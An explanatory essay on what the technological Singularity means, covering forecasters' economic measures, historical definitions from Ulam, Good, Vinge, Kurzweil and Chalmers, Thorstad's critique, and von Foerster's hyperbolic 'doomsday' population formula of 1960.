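# What the Singularity means and how forecasters define transformative change

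## The claims and the measures needed to judge them

The Singularity refers to several claims about runaway technological change, most of which now concern artificial intelligence (AI). Some people use the term for the moment when machines can improve themselves, others for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, and others for a time after which nobody can predict what technology will do. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Many forecasters avoid the word and ask instead whether AI will be transformative, which usually means that it will change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

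The evidence needed to judge Altman's claim that the Singularity has arrived depends on what he meant by the term, and two news outlets defined it differently on the same day. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), described it as a threshold at which AI can improve itself and so set off rapid progress. Testing that version would require evidence that AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as the point at which AI surpasses humans, which could be tested by comparing machines and people on the same tasks. Altman also said that it would be "hugely positive" for the world, which could be checked against figures on incomes, health or work. He gave no date at which to check because, as reported in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in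 the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he thinks AI has moved along an exponential curve without a single tipping point.

### Capability, pace and impact

Claims about transformative change can be sorted by subject. Capability claims are about what AI can do, such as whether it can prove a theorem or run a company's accounts. Pace claims are about how fast the technology is changing. Impact claims are about what happens to society, including incomes, jobs, health and who holds power.

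Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a firm sells a program that fills in tax returns. If the program took thirty years of slow work to match the best accountants, and the law still requires an accountant to prepare every return by hand, then the claim about capability is true, but nothing is changing fast, and accountants and taxpayers live as they did before. Suppose instead that the program is new, and that it got 96% of returns wrong in January, 48% in February and 24% in March. The claim about pace is true because the error rate halves every month, but the program is still worse than a trainee and nobody buys it. Only the claim about impact is true if the program has hardly changed in ten years and makes more mistakes than an accountant, but costs almost nothing, so most households switch to it and most of the country's accountancy firms close.

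Informed people disagree mainly about impact. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts for the United States from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, only somewhat above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the medium run.

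Karger and colleagues then estimated how much of the experts' disagreement came from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress and how much came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Most of it came from beliefs about the economic effects. Two economists may therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still expect very different economies, and new demonstrations of AI capability may not bring their forecasts closer together.

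### The economic measures

Claims about impact often depend on a few economic statistics. The recent figures below are mostly American because the United States publishes such data quickly and in detail.

**Real gross domestic product (real GDP)** is the inflation-adjusted value of what a country produces in a year. In the United States it grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace in three years according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. Output in the quarter itself rose by 1.1% (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). Investment in AI was one reason for this growth, but that is weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy, because when firms buy American-made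 software and equipment, the spending adds to GDP immediately, whether or not the purchase ever makes anybody more productive.

**Gross world product** is the same sum for the whole world, and it has grown roughly 3% a year in recent decades. Economists compile it from national accounts, and the result depends somewhat on how they convert currencies.

**Total factor productivity** is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that it rose by 0.8% in 2025 for American private business outside farming. Output grew by 2.6% and combined labour and capital by 1.7%, so about two thirds of the growth came from using more labour and capital, and the rest from using them better. The measure is therefore a useful check on GDP during an investment boom. A single year proves little, though, because the measure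 varies widely from year to year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a rise of 3.9% in 2021, a fall of 1.1% in 2022 and a rise of 1.6% in 2023.

**The labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The share generally falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. In that quarter, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, while real hourly pay rose by 1.1%. Somebody who expects AI to take over human work would expect this pattern, but a new record low would not have been surprising without AI, because the share has been falling for decades. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline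 to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad.

**Labour-force participation** is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It helps in interpreting the unemployment rate, which can fall when people give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. In the United States, participation slipped from 61.9% to 61.8% in November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the unemployment rate fell because 178,000 people left the labour force.

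People may have left the labor force for reasons other than AI. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) points to retiring baby boomers and the government's restrictions on immigration. Long-range forecasters also have to separate AI's effect from other causes. When Karger and colleagues asked experts to assume rapid AI progress, with systems that surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed only about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

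### Growth rates and doubling times

Small differences between growth rates are hard to picture, and it is easier to think in doubling times. Something that grows by the same percentage every year always takes the same number of years to double. If the yearly growth rate is *g*, written as a decimal (0.02 for 2%), then

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

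| Growth per year | Output doubles in about | Output after 25 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. The forecasts above sit near the top of the table. Growth of 2.5% a year doubles output in 28 years. The experts whom Karger and colleagues consulted expected growth of around 4% under rapid AI progress, which doubles output in a little under 18 years. That is a large difference over a working life, but countries have grown at 4% before, and it is far below the 15% or 30% in the lower rows.

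Doubling times are only meaningful if the growth rate lasts. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP Price Index* (2026), reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5% in the fourth. The economy would double in 16 years at the first rate and in about 139 years at the second.

### A higher level or faster growth

AI could make a country richer in two ways that look alike at first. It could raise output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, or it could raise the growth rate permanently.

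If AI makes an economy that grows by 2% a year 10% more productive, with the gain spread evenly over five years, growth runs at about 4% during those years. By then every firm has the new tools, so growth returns to 2%, and the country stays 10% richer than it would otherwise have been. If AI instead lifts growth from 2% to 2.5% permanently, perhaps because it makes research more productive year after year, the economy is smaller than in the first case for almost twenty years and larger after that. After a century its output is 11.8 times what it was at the start, against 8.0 times with the one-off gain.

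Growth would be 4% during the first five years of the one-off gain, the same rate that the experts expected under rapid AI progress, so the growth figures alone would not show whether it would last. The distinction also matters when writing a criterion for transformation. A rule based on one year of fast growth would count a temporary catch-up, or a rebound from a recession, as a transformation. A rule based on permanently faster growth would exclude a case in which AI raised output tenfold over a few decades and growth then went back to 2%, though few people would dismiss a change of that size.

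### Turning a claim into a question

Forecasters use the word operationalisation for turning a loose claim into something that people can observe and date. "AI is transforming the American economy" is a loose claim. A forecaster could operationalise it, to take an invented example, as "US real GDP will grow by more than 5% in the calendar year 2030". People can put a probability on that statement, and in 2031 they will know who was closer. The new statement is narrower, so it would miss a year in which AI changed schools and hospitals without adding much to measured output. It would also count a boom that had nothing to do with AI. Claims about capability need the same treatment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but surveys define it differently, so their respondents are answering different questions.

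Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how a bet or a forecasting question comes out. They need to specify which release of a statistic counts, because official statistics are revised after publication. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 1.4% in its first estimate in February 2026, at 0.7% in March and at 0.5% in April. The outcome of a bet on whether growth in that quarter would exceed 1% would have depended on which release was used. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised up from 3.4% to 4.3%, and a large part of the revision came from new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times. A third estimate was due on 23 December.

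The labour share has the same problem. Daily Sabah reported 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026 as a record low. The next quarter's 53.0% could also be a record low only if statisticians had since revised the earlier figure upwards. A bet on whether the share would fall below 53% could therefore have paid out on a figure that was replaced three months later.

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts once the outcome is known. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49, so lower is better. A superforecaster is a person with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the study by Karger and colleagues.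 Such a record is a good reason to listen to someone about growth next year, but a weaker reason to trust their figure for 2050, because tournaments mostly ask about events a few months or years away and nobody has yet built up a record on questions that take decades to resolve.

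## Different meanings of the Singularity

The two news outlets that explained Altman's remark in July 2026 were repeating parts of older arguments. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that AI will improve itself and set off rapid progress, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that the arrival of minds greater than ours will be a turning point in history. Others have used "Singularity" to mean the quickening pace of technology in general, or the end of the way of life that people know. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists many more meanings. Anders Sandberg reported in *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) that the confusion had led some critics to argue for avoiding the term altogether.

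### The end of human affairs as we know them

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word into discussions of technology in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of his friend, who helped found game theory and computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing human life. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

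The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* falls towards zero and has no value at zero. An essential singularity is a more extreme kind, near which the function does not approach any single value, even infinity. It is unclear whether von Neumann meant anything so exact, since Ulam was paraphrasing him.

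The passage does not mention AI, and it comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. Its claim about impact is very broad, because "as we know them" could refer to anything from the end of paid work to the end of the species. Ulam also gave a reason to be cautious about von Neumann's forecasts. Von Neumann had guessed the events of the Second World War remarkably well, but afterwards he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, which did not happen.

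### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

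Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his argument, which only describes what would happen once the machine existed. A bigger problem is that repeated improvement need not lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's conclusion follows only if the gains don't shrink too quickly.

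His claim is about how capable machines become and how quickly, and he treated the effect on society as a consequence. In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, a website that collects quotations, he predicted that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He also declined to guess what design principles the later machines would use, which is close to the view Vinge made famous.

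### A limit to prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's runaway process but defined the Singularity by its effect on human knowledge, as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Minds greater than ours would then drive progress, and people could no more foresee the results than animals could foresee human civilisation. Vinge said science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set unimaginable futures millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable within decades.

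Vernor Vinge gave four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build an intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

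Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and cause true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he started writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months. If the Singularity were not going to happen, he expected improvements in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up." This period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

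Vinge's essay is less strict about prediction than his definition suggests, since it makes several predictions about a world that he said our models could not describe. He forecast that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever adopts it. He thought human extinction was possible, and he expected superhuman minds to share thoughts with one another much faster than speech allows. In practice, he seems to have held a weaker view that is easier to defend, which is that people could predict some of the future's outline but not its details. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot say where a strong program will move but can confidently predict that it will win.

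Twelve years later, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. This claim is about capability and could come true without making the future any harder to predict. Anyone who uses Vinge's term therefore still has to say whether they mean the arrival of greater-than-human minds or the failure of forecasts.

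### Accelerating change and the year 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a version of the Singularity in which the future can be forecast well. In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, summarises the law as an exponential increase in the speed of technological change, and of evolutionary processes in general. The discussion site LessWrong lists the trends that the law's supporters usually cite, including computer hardware, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

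Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which was also his estimate for all human brains combined. He assumed that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times that capacity.

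Kurzweil's calculation assumes that the price of computing will keep falling at the projected rate, and that a given number of calculations per second amounts to a given quantity of intelligence. Anyone can check the first assumption as the years pass. Price data can't confirm the second, so even if hardware prices followed his curve exactly, a critic could deny that the machines of 2045 were a billion times as intelligent as humanity.

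He also expected people to merge with their machines, so that human thinking would become partly biological and partly artificial. This makes his Singularity very different from Good's, in which the machines leave people behind. Kurzweil's version also has no natural starting point. A quantity that doubles every year grows at the same rate throughout, so no year stands out as the start, and 2045 is when Kurzweil judged the total to be large enough. Altman's remark about an exponential curve with no single tipping point fits this version better than the two the news outlets offered.

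### Which meanings fit together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, compared these ideas in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He associated the Accelerating Change school with Kurzweil, the Event Horizon school with Vinge and the Intelligence Explosion school with Good. For each school, he described a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

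The core claims of the three schools are consistent and support one another. According to the Accelerating Change school, new technology helps produce more technology, so people should expect more change in the future than they have seen in the past. If so, technology may soon improve on human intelligence, which would make the future far stranger than new gadgets could, according to the Event Horizon school. And since intelligence is the source of technology, smarter minds could create still smarter ones, which is the core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school.

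The three strong claims are incompatible. Under strong Accelerating Change, technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive. Under strong Event Horizon, nobody can predict anything once minds smarter than ours exist. Under the strong Intelligence Explosion, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so machines rapidly become superintelligent.

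Yudkowsky pointed out that a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, while also expecting smarter-than-human AI in 2040, contradicts two of the strong claims. If superhuman minds are unpredictable, the forecaster can't justify extending the curve past 2040. If those minds set off an intelligence explosion, the curve is far too low, because machines that think at the speed of electronics would take over research that had gone at the speed of human brains. The explosion and the limit to prediction are also hard to reconcile with each other, since "machines will quickly approach the physical limits of intelligence" is itself a prediction about what happens afterwards.

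Sandberg's overview also distinguishes accelerating change, which is a pattern, from self-improving technology, which is one possible cause of it. For instance, engineers use fast computers to design faster ones, and this loop can run for decades without any machine becoming smarter than the engineers. Evidence that technology improves technology is therefore only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

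His list has nine meanings, some of which almost reverse the usual ones. In one, the Singularity is the moment when technological progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky found the same definition in an old FAQ by the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, and complained that nothing follows from it. In another, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. This meaning depends on equations that need separate treatment.

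### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into steps that people can accept or reject separately. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

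1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Defeaters could include a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The argument does not require sudden change, since "before long" can mean centuries and "soon afterwards" can mean decades.

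The second premise depends on how people reach AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as a training process that gives better results with better algorithms, the same method should eventually produce AI above human level. If they could only produce intelligence by something like ordinary human reproduction, they would not get past human level this way, because parents cannot adjust the process to produce greater intelligence.

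The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 generations, the latest machine is a thousand times as intelligent as the original designer, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where such multiples are meaningful. The thesis rules out the shrinking gains that would defeat Good's version of the argument.

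The thesis still doesn't specify how fast this happens. If each generation takes a week, the 73 generations take less than a year and a half. If each takes a year because engineers have to build new chip factories, the whole process takes most of a human lifetime, which many people would not call an explosion.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024) challenges the argument's claims about growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He says that any singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. In the version he criticises, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, which is supposed to grow until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and humanity's fate depends on them.

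Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. In Chalmers's terms, he accepted most of what the first premise needs but doubted that machines would go on to reach AI++. To get there, intelligence would have to grow extremely fast for a long time. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Thorstad thought such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gave four further reasons to doubt it.

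**Ideas become harder to find** because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the United States, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Economists estimate that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because companies put in far more money and labour.

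**One slow step can limit the speed of a whole process.** If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous but doesn't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories, for example, all take time to build.

Circuits face physical limits. Engineers have already made transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and too much power makes circuits overheat.

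**Intelligence may grow much more slowly than hardware.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expected most readers to find implausible. He cited research finding that, in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power gave only linear improvements in performance. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's billionfold figure for 2045.

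Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of the kind. A small difference in ability had apparently made an enormous difference to the result. Thorstad replied that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would continue through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

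Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, had argued that the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. His case for accelerating percentage growth assumed that progress becomes easier as machines improve. As evidence, he cited a history in which capacity doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But the figures on computer chips show that effort rose. When Thorstad corrected for this, the same history suggested that progress gets harder.

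### The best reply

These criticisms show that Chalmers and Bostrom gave too little evidence, but diminishing returns do not rule out an intelligence explosion. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper made the strongest case for this. Standard economic models of innovation assume that ideas become harder to find, yet they predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful work and the resulting income can pay for more AI workers. In that case, the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research.

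Progress speeds up if each doubling of an AI system's research ability requires less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it requires more. Suppose each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work. Ideas are getting harder to find, as Thorstad says, but the system is twice as productive after each doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. If each doubling instead requires 2.5 times as much work, the doublings take 12, 15 and almost 19 months.

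Thorstad's own figures for computer chips would fall on the fast side of that line if twice as many transistors made a machine twice as good at research, which is a generous assumption. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years while transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Doubling a machine's research ability would far more than offset that increase. Thorstad would reject the assumption because he thinks intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. The disagreement therefore depends much more on that claim than on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

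His evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point advantage means about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much useful research a system can do, which is what the argument depends on. Yudkowsky had himself reframed the intelligence explosion in 2013 as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in further intelligence, which he called an open problem.

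Another commenter on Harris's summary also partly answered the point about slow steps, noting that AI developers can often substitute one input for another. A company that is short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it. Substitution works less well for a chip factory that takes years to build, so it matters which kind of explosion is meant. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. If software improvements alone are too weak to produce an explosion, better software and better chip designs together might still be enough. The result would probably be slower than the explosion Bostrom described, which takes anywhere from minutes to years.

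Some of the disagreement was about what "singularity" means. One commenter wanted it to mean that the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, which implies growth of about 26% a year. Another objected that Thorstad was writing about a technological singularity, and that a higher growth rate is different from one that keeps rising. An economy could grow that fast while machines remained firmly under human control and far less capable than AI++.

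### What would count for and against each meaning

People could reasonably choose different observations from those in the last table, which are not official tests. But the table shows that the same evidence can support one meaning of the Singularity and have no bearing on another.

| Meaning | Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Does it imply a change in ordinary life? |
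|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of familiar human affairs | Accelerating technology leads to a point after which human affairs cannot continue as people know them. | Within a few decades, institutions that have lasted for centuries, such as paid work or national governments, disappear or lose their purpose. | Technology keeps accelerating for decades and those institutions carry on. | Yes, by definition, but the claim leaves open which change. |
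| Intelligence explosion | Machines that design better machines become far more intelligent than people at an accelerating rate. | AI systems do nearly all the research behind their successors, and each equal gain takes less time than the last. | AI systems do nearly all of that research, but the gains shrink or take longer. | Not by itself. Good predicted such a change, and Thorstad's definition includes one. |
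| Limit to prediction | Nobody can foresee what happens after minds greater than ours exist. | Machines surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and forecasters with good records start to do no better than chance on questions about society. | Machines surpass people in the same way, and forecasts remain about as accurate as before. | No. It implies that nobody can know, although Vinge expected enormous changes. |
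| Accelerating change | Technology improves along smooth exponential curves, people merge with machines, and machine intelligence reaches Kurzweil's billionfold figure in 2045. | Computing follows the projected curve, and people come to depend on artificial hardware for much of their own thinking. | The curves flatten long before 2045, or computing grows as projected and human abilities hardly change. | The curves alone do not. The merger with machines does. |

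## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

In one of the meanings on Sandberg's list, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. This is the closest to the mathematical sense of "singularity", because some simple growth equations reach infinity after a finite number of years. Researchers have fitted such equations to the human population and the world economy, and the best-known fit reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

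### How a formula becomes infinite

Something that grows by a fixed percentage never becomes infinite. At 3% a year, an economy doubles about every 23 years, and after a thousand years it is roughly ten trillion times its original size, which is absurdly large but still finite.

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with size. Write *x* for the size of the economy and suppose that

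d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*^(1+*e*),

where d*x*/d*t* is the amount by which *x* grows per year, *k* is a constant, and *e* measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *g* = *k*·*x*^*e*. If *e* is zero, the rate is always *k*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *e* is 1, an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate.

Solving the equation from a starting size *x*₀ gives

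1/*x*^*e* = 1/*x*₀^*e* − *e*·*k*·*t*.

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so if *e* is above zero it eventually reaches zero. The left-hand side can only be zero if *x* is infinite. Since the starting growth rate *g*₀ equals *k*·*x*₀^*e*, this happens at

*t** = 1/(*e*·*g*₀).

With a starting growth rate of 3%, *t** is 33 years if *e* is 1 and 67 years if *e* is 0.5. The table shows an economy that starts at 100.

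| Year | Exponential growth (*e* = 0) | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 157 | 166 | 182 |
| 30 | 246 | 331 | 1,000 |
| 33 | 269 | 392 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 605 | 10,000 | no value |
| 66 | 724 | 1,000,000 | no value |

When *e* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes almost 17 years, the next about 8, the next about 4, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within 33 years and 4 months.

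Most of the acceleration comes near the end. When *e* is 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so it is only 6% halfway through and reaches 30% with a little over three years to go. For the first fifteen years, the three columns are close enough that errors in the historical data could hide the differences between them. The date is also sensitive to the inputs. If growth starts at 2% instead of 3%, the date moves from 33 years away to 50. If growth starts at 3% but *e* is 0.1, the date is more than three centuries away.

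### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a jar. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at producing food and overcoming hazards. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of the world population over about two thousand years. They got

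*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is almost 1, so the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. It implied growth of about 1.5% in 1960, with *e* close to 1, and 1/0.015 is 67 years.

The estimated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was never a serious prediction. That day would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The call for population control was more serious. The paper argued that technology would keep everyone fed, so people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving, and that the world should cut its birth rate by about half. Critics wrote to *Science* calling the prediction "ridiculous" and "manifestly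 absurd", according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

The formula did well for a long time. The table compares its value for the middle of each year with the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
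| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

In 1987 the cybernetics researcher Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026) that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 5.7 billion for that year, so close to the actual total that whether population was ahead or behind depends on which estimates one uses.

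By then the theory behind the formula had been wrong for thirty years. The formula required the growth rate to rise with the population, but the rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then fell while the population kept rising. Growth in the 1960s had been so far above the predicted rate that the total stayed ahead of schedule for decades, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was doing well long after its main assumption had failed. By the middle of 2025 the formula predicted growth of 72% a year, and the actual rate was below 1%.

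### Why the fit failed

The growth that von Foerster fitted came largely from falling death rates, especially among children. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that far more babies survived, though people were not having many more of them. That improvement in survival could happen only once, because when nearly all children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent. Biology also limits how many children a woman can have, so births could never have kept up with a hyperbolic curve.

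Von Foerster had called for a mechanism to control the population, which he compared to a thermostat. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, argued in Tiroler Tageszeitung that people already had one. As child deaths fell, they wanted fewer children, and people surveyed in most of the world now say they want about two. Ediev still thought the formula might have captured a real feedback, in which larger populations may produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive, but he thought it could not last.

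When the date arrived, most of the commentary was about forecasting. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna had planned a "doomsday conference" for the day. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarised several lessons drawn by Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, including that the way people build a model limits the results it can give. The equation above is a clear example, because if *e* is above zero, it reaches infinity whatever data go into it, and the data only determine the date. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) mistakenly called the model exponential, although an exponential model would not have given a date.

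According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall argued in *Science* that von Foerster's mathematics was valid but that he mistook a passing demographic pattern for a universal law. Birchenall saw the same risk in forecasts about AI, where rapid progress can be real and important without accelerating forever, and in worries about depopulation. To illustrate the latter, he extended Japan's current population decline to the whole planet, which put the disappearance of the last person on 5 May 3108.

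### Later fits to population

Later researchers have found that quite different dates fit the population data about equally well. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to von Foerster's. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* shows a reasonable fit with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

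Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/*N*, where *N* is the population, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that reaches zero when *N* becomes infinite. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and it would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve that would have become infinite in 3130. He attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

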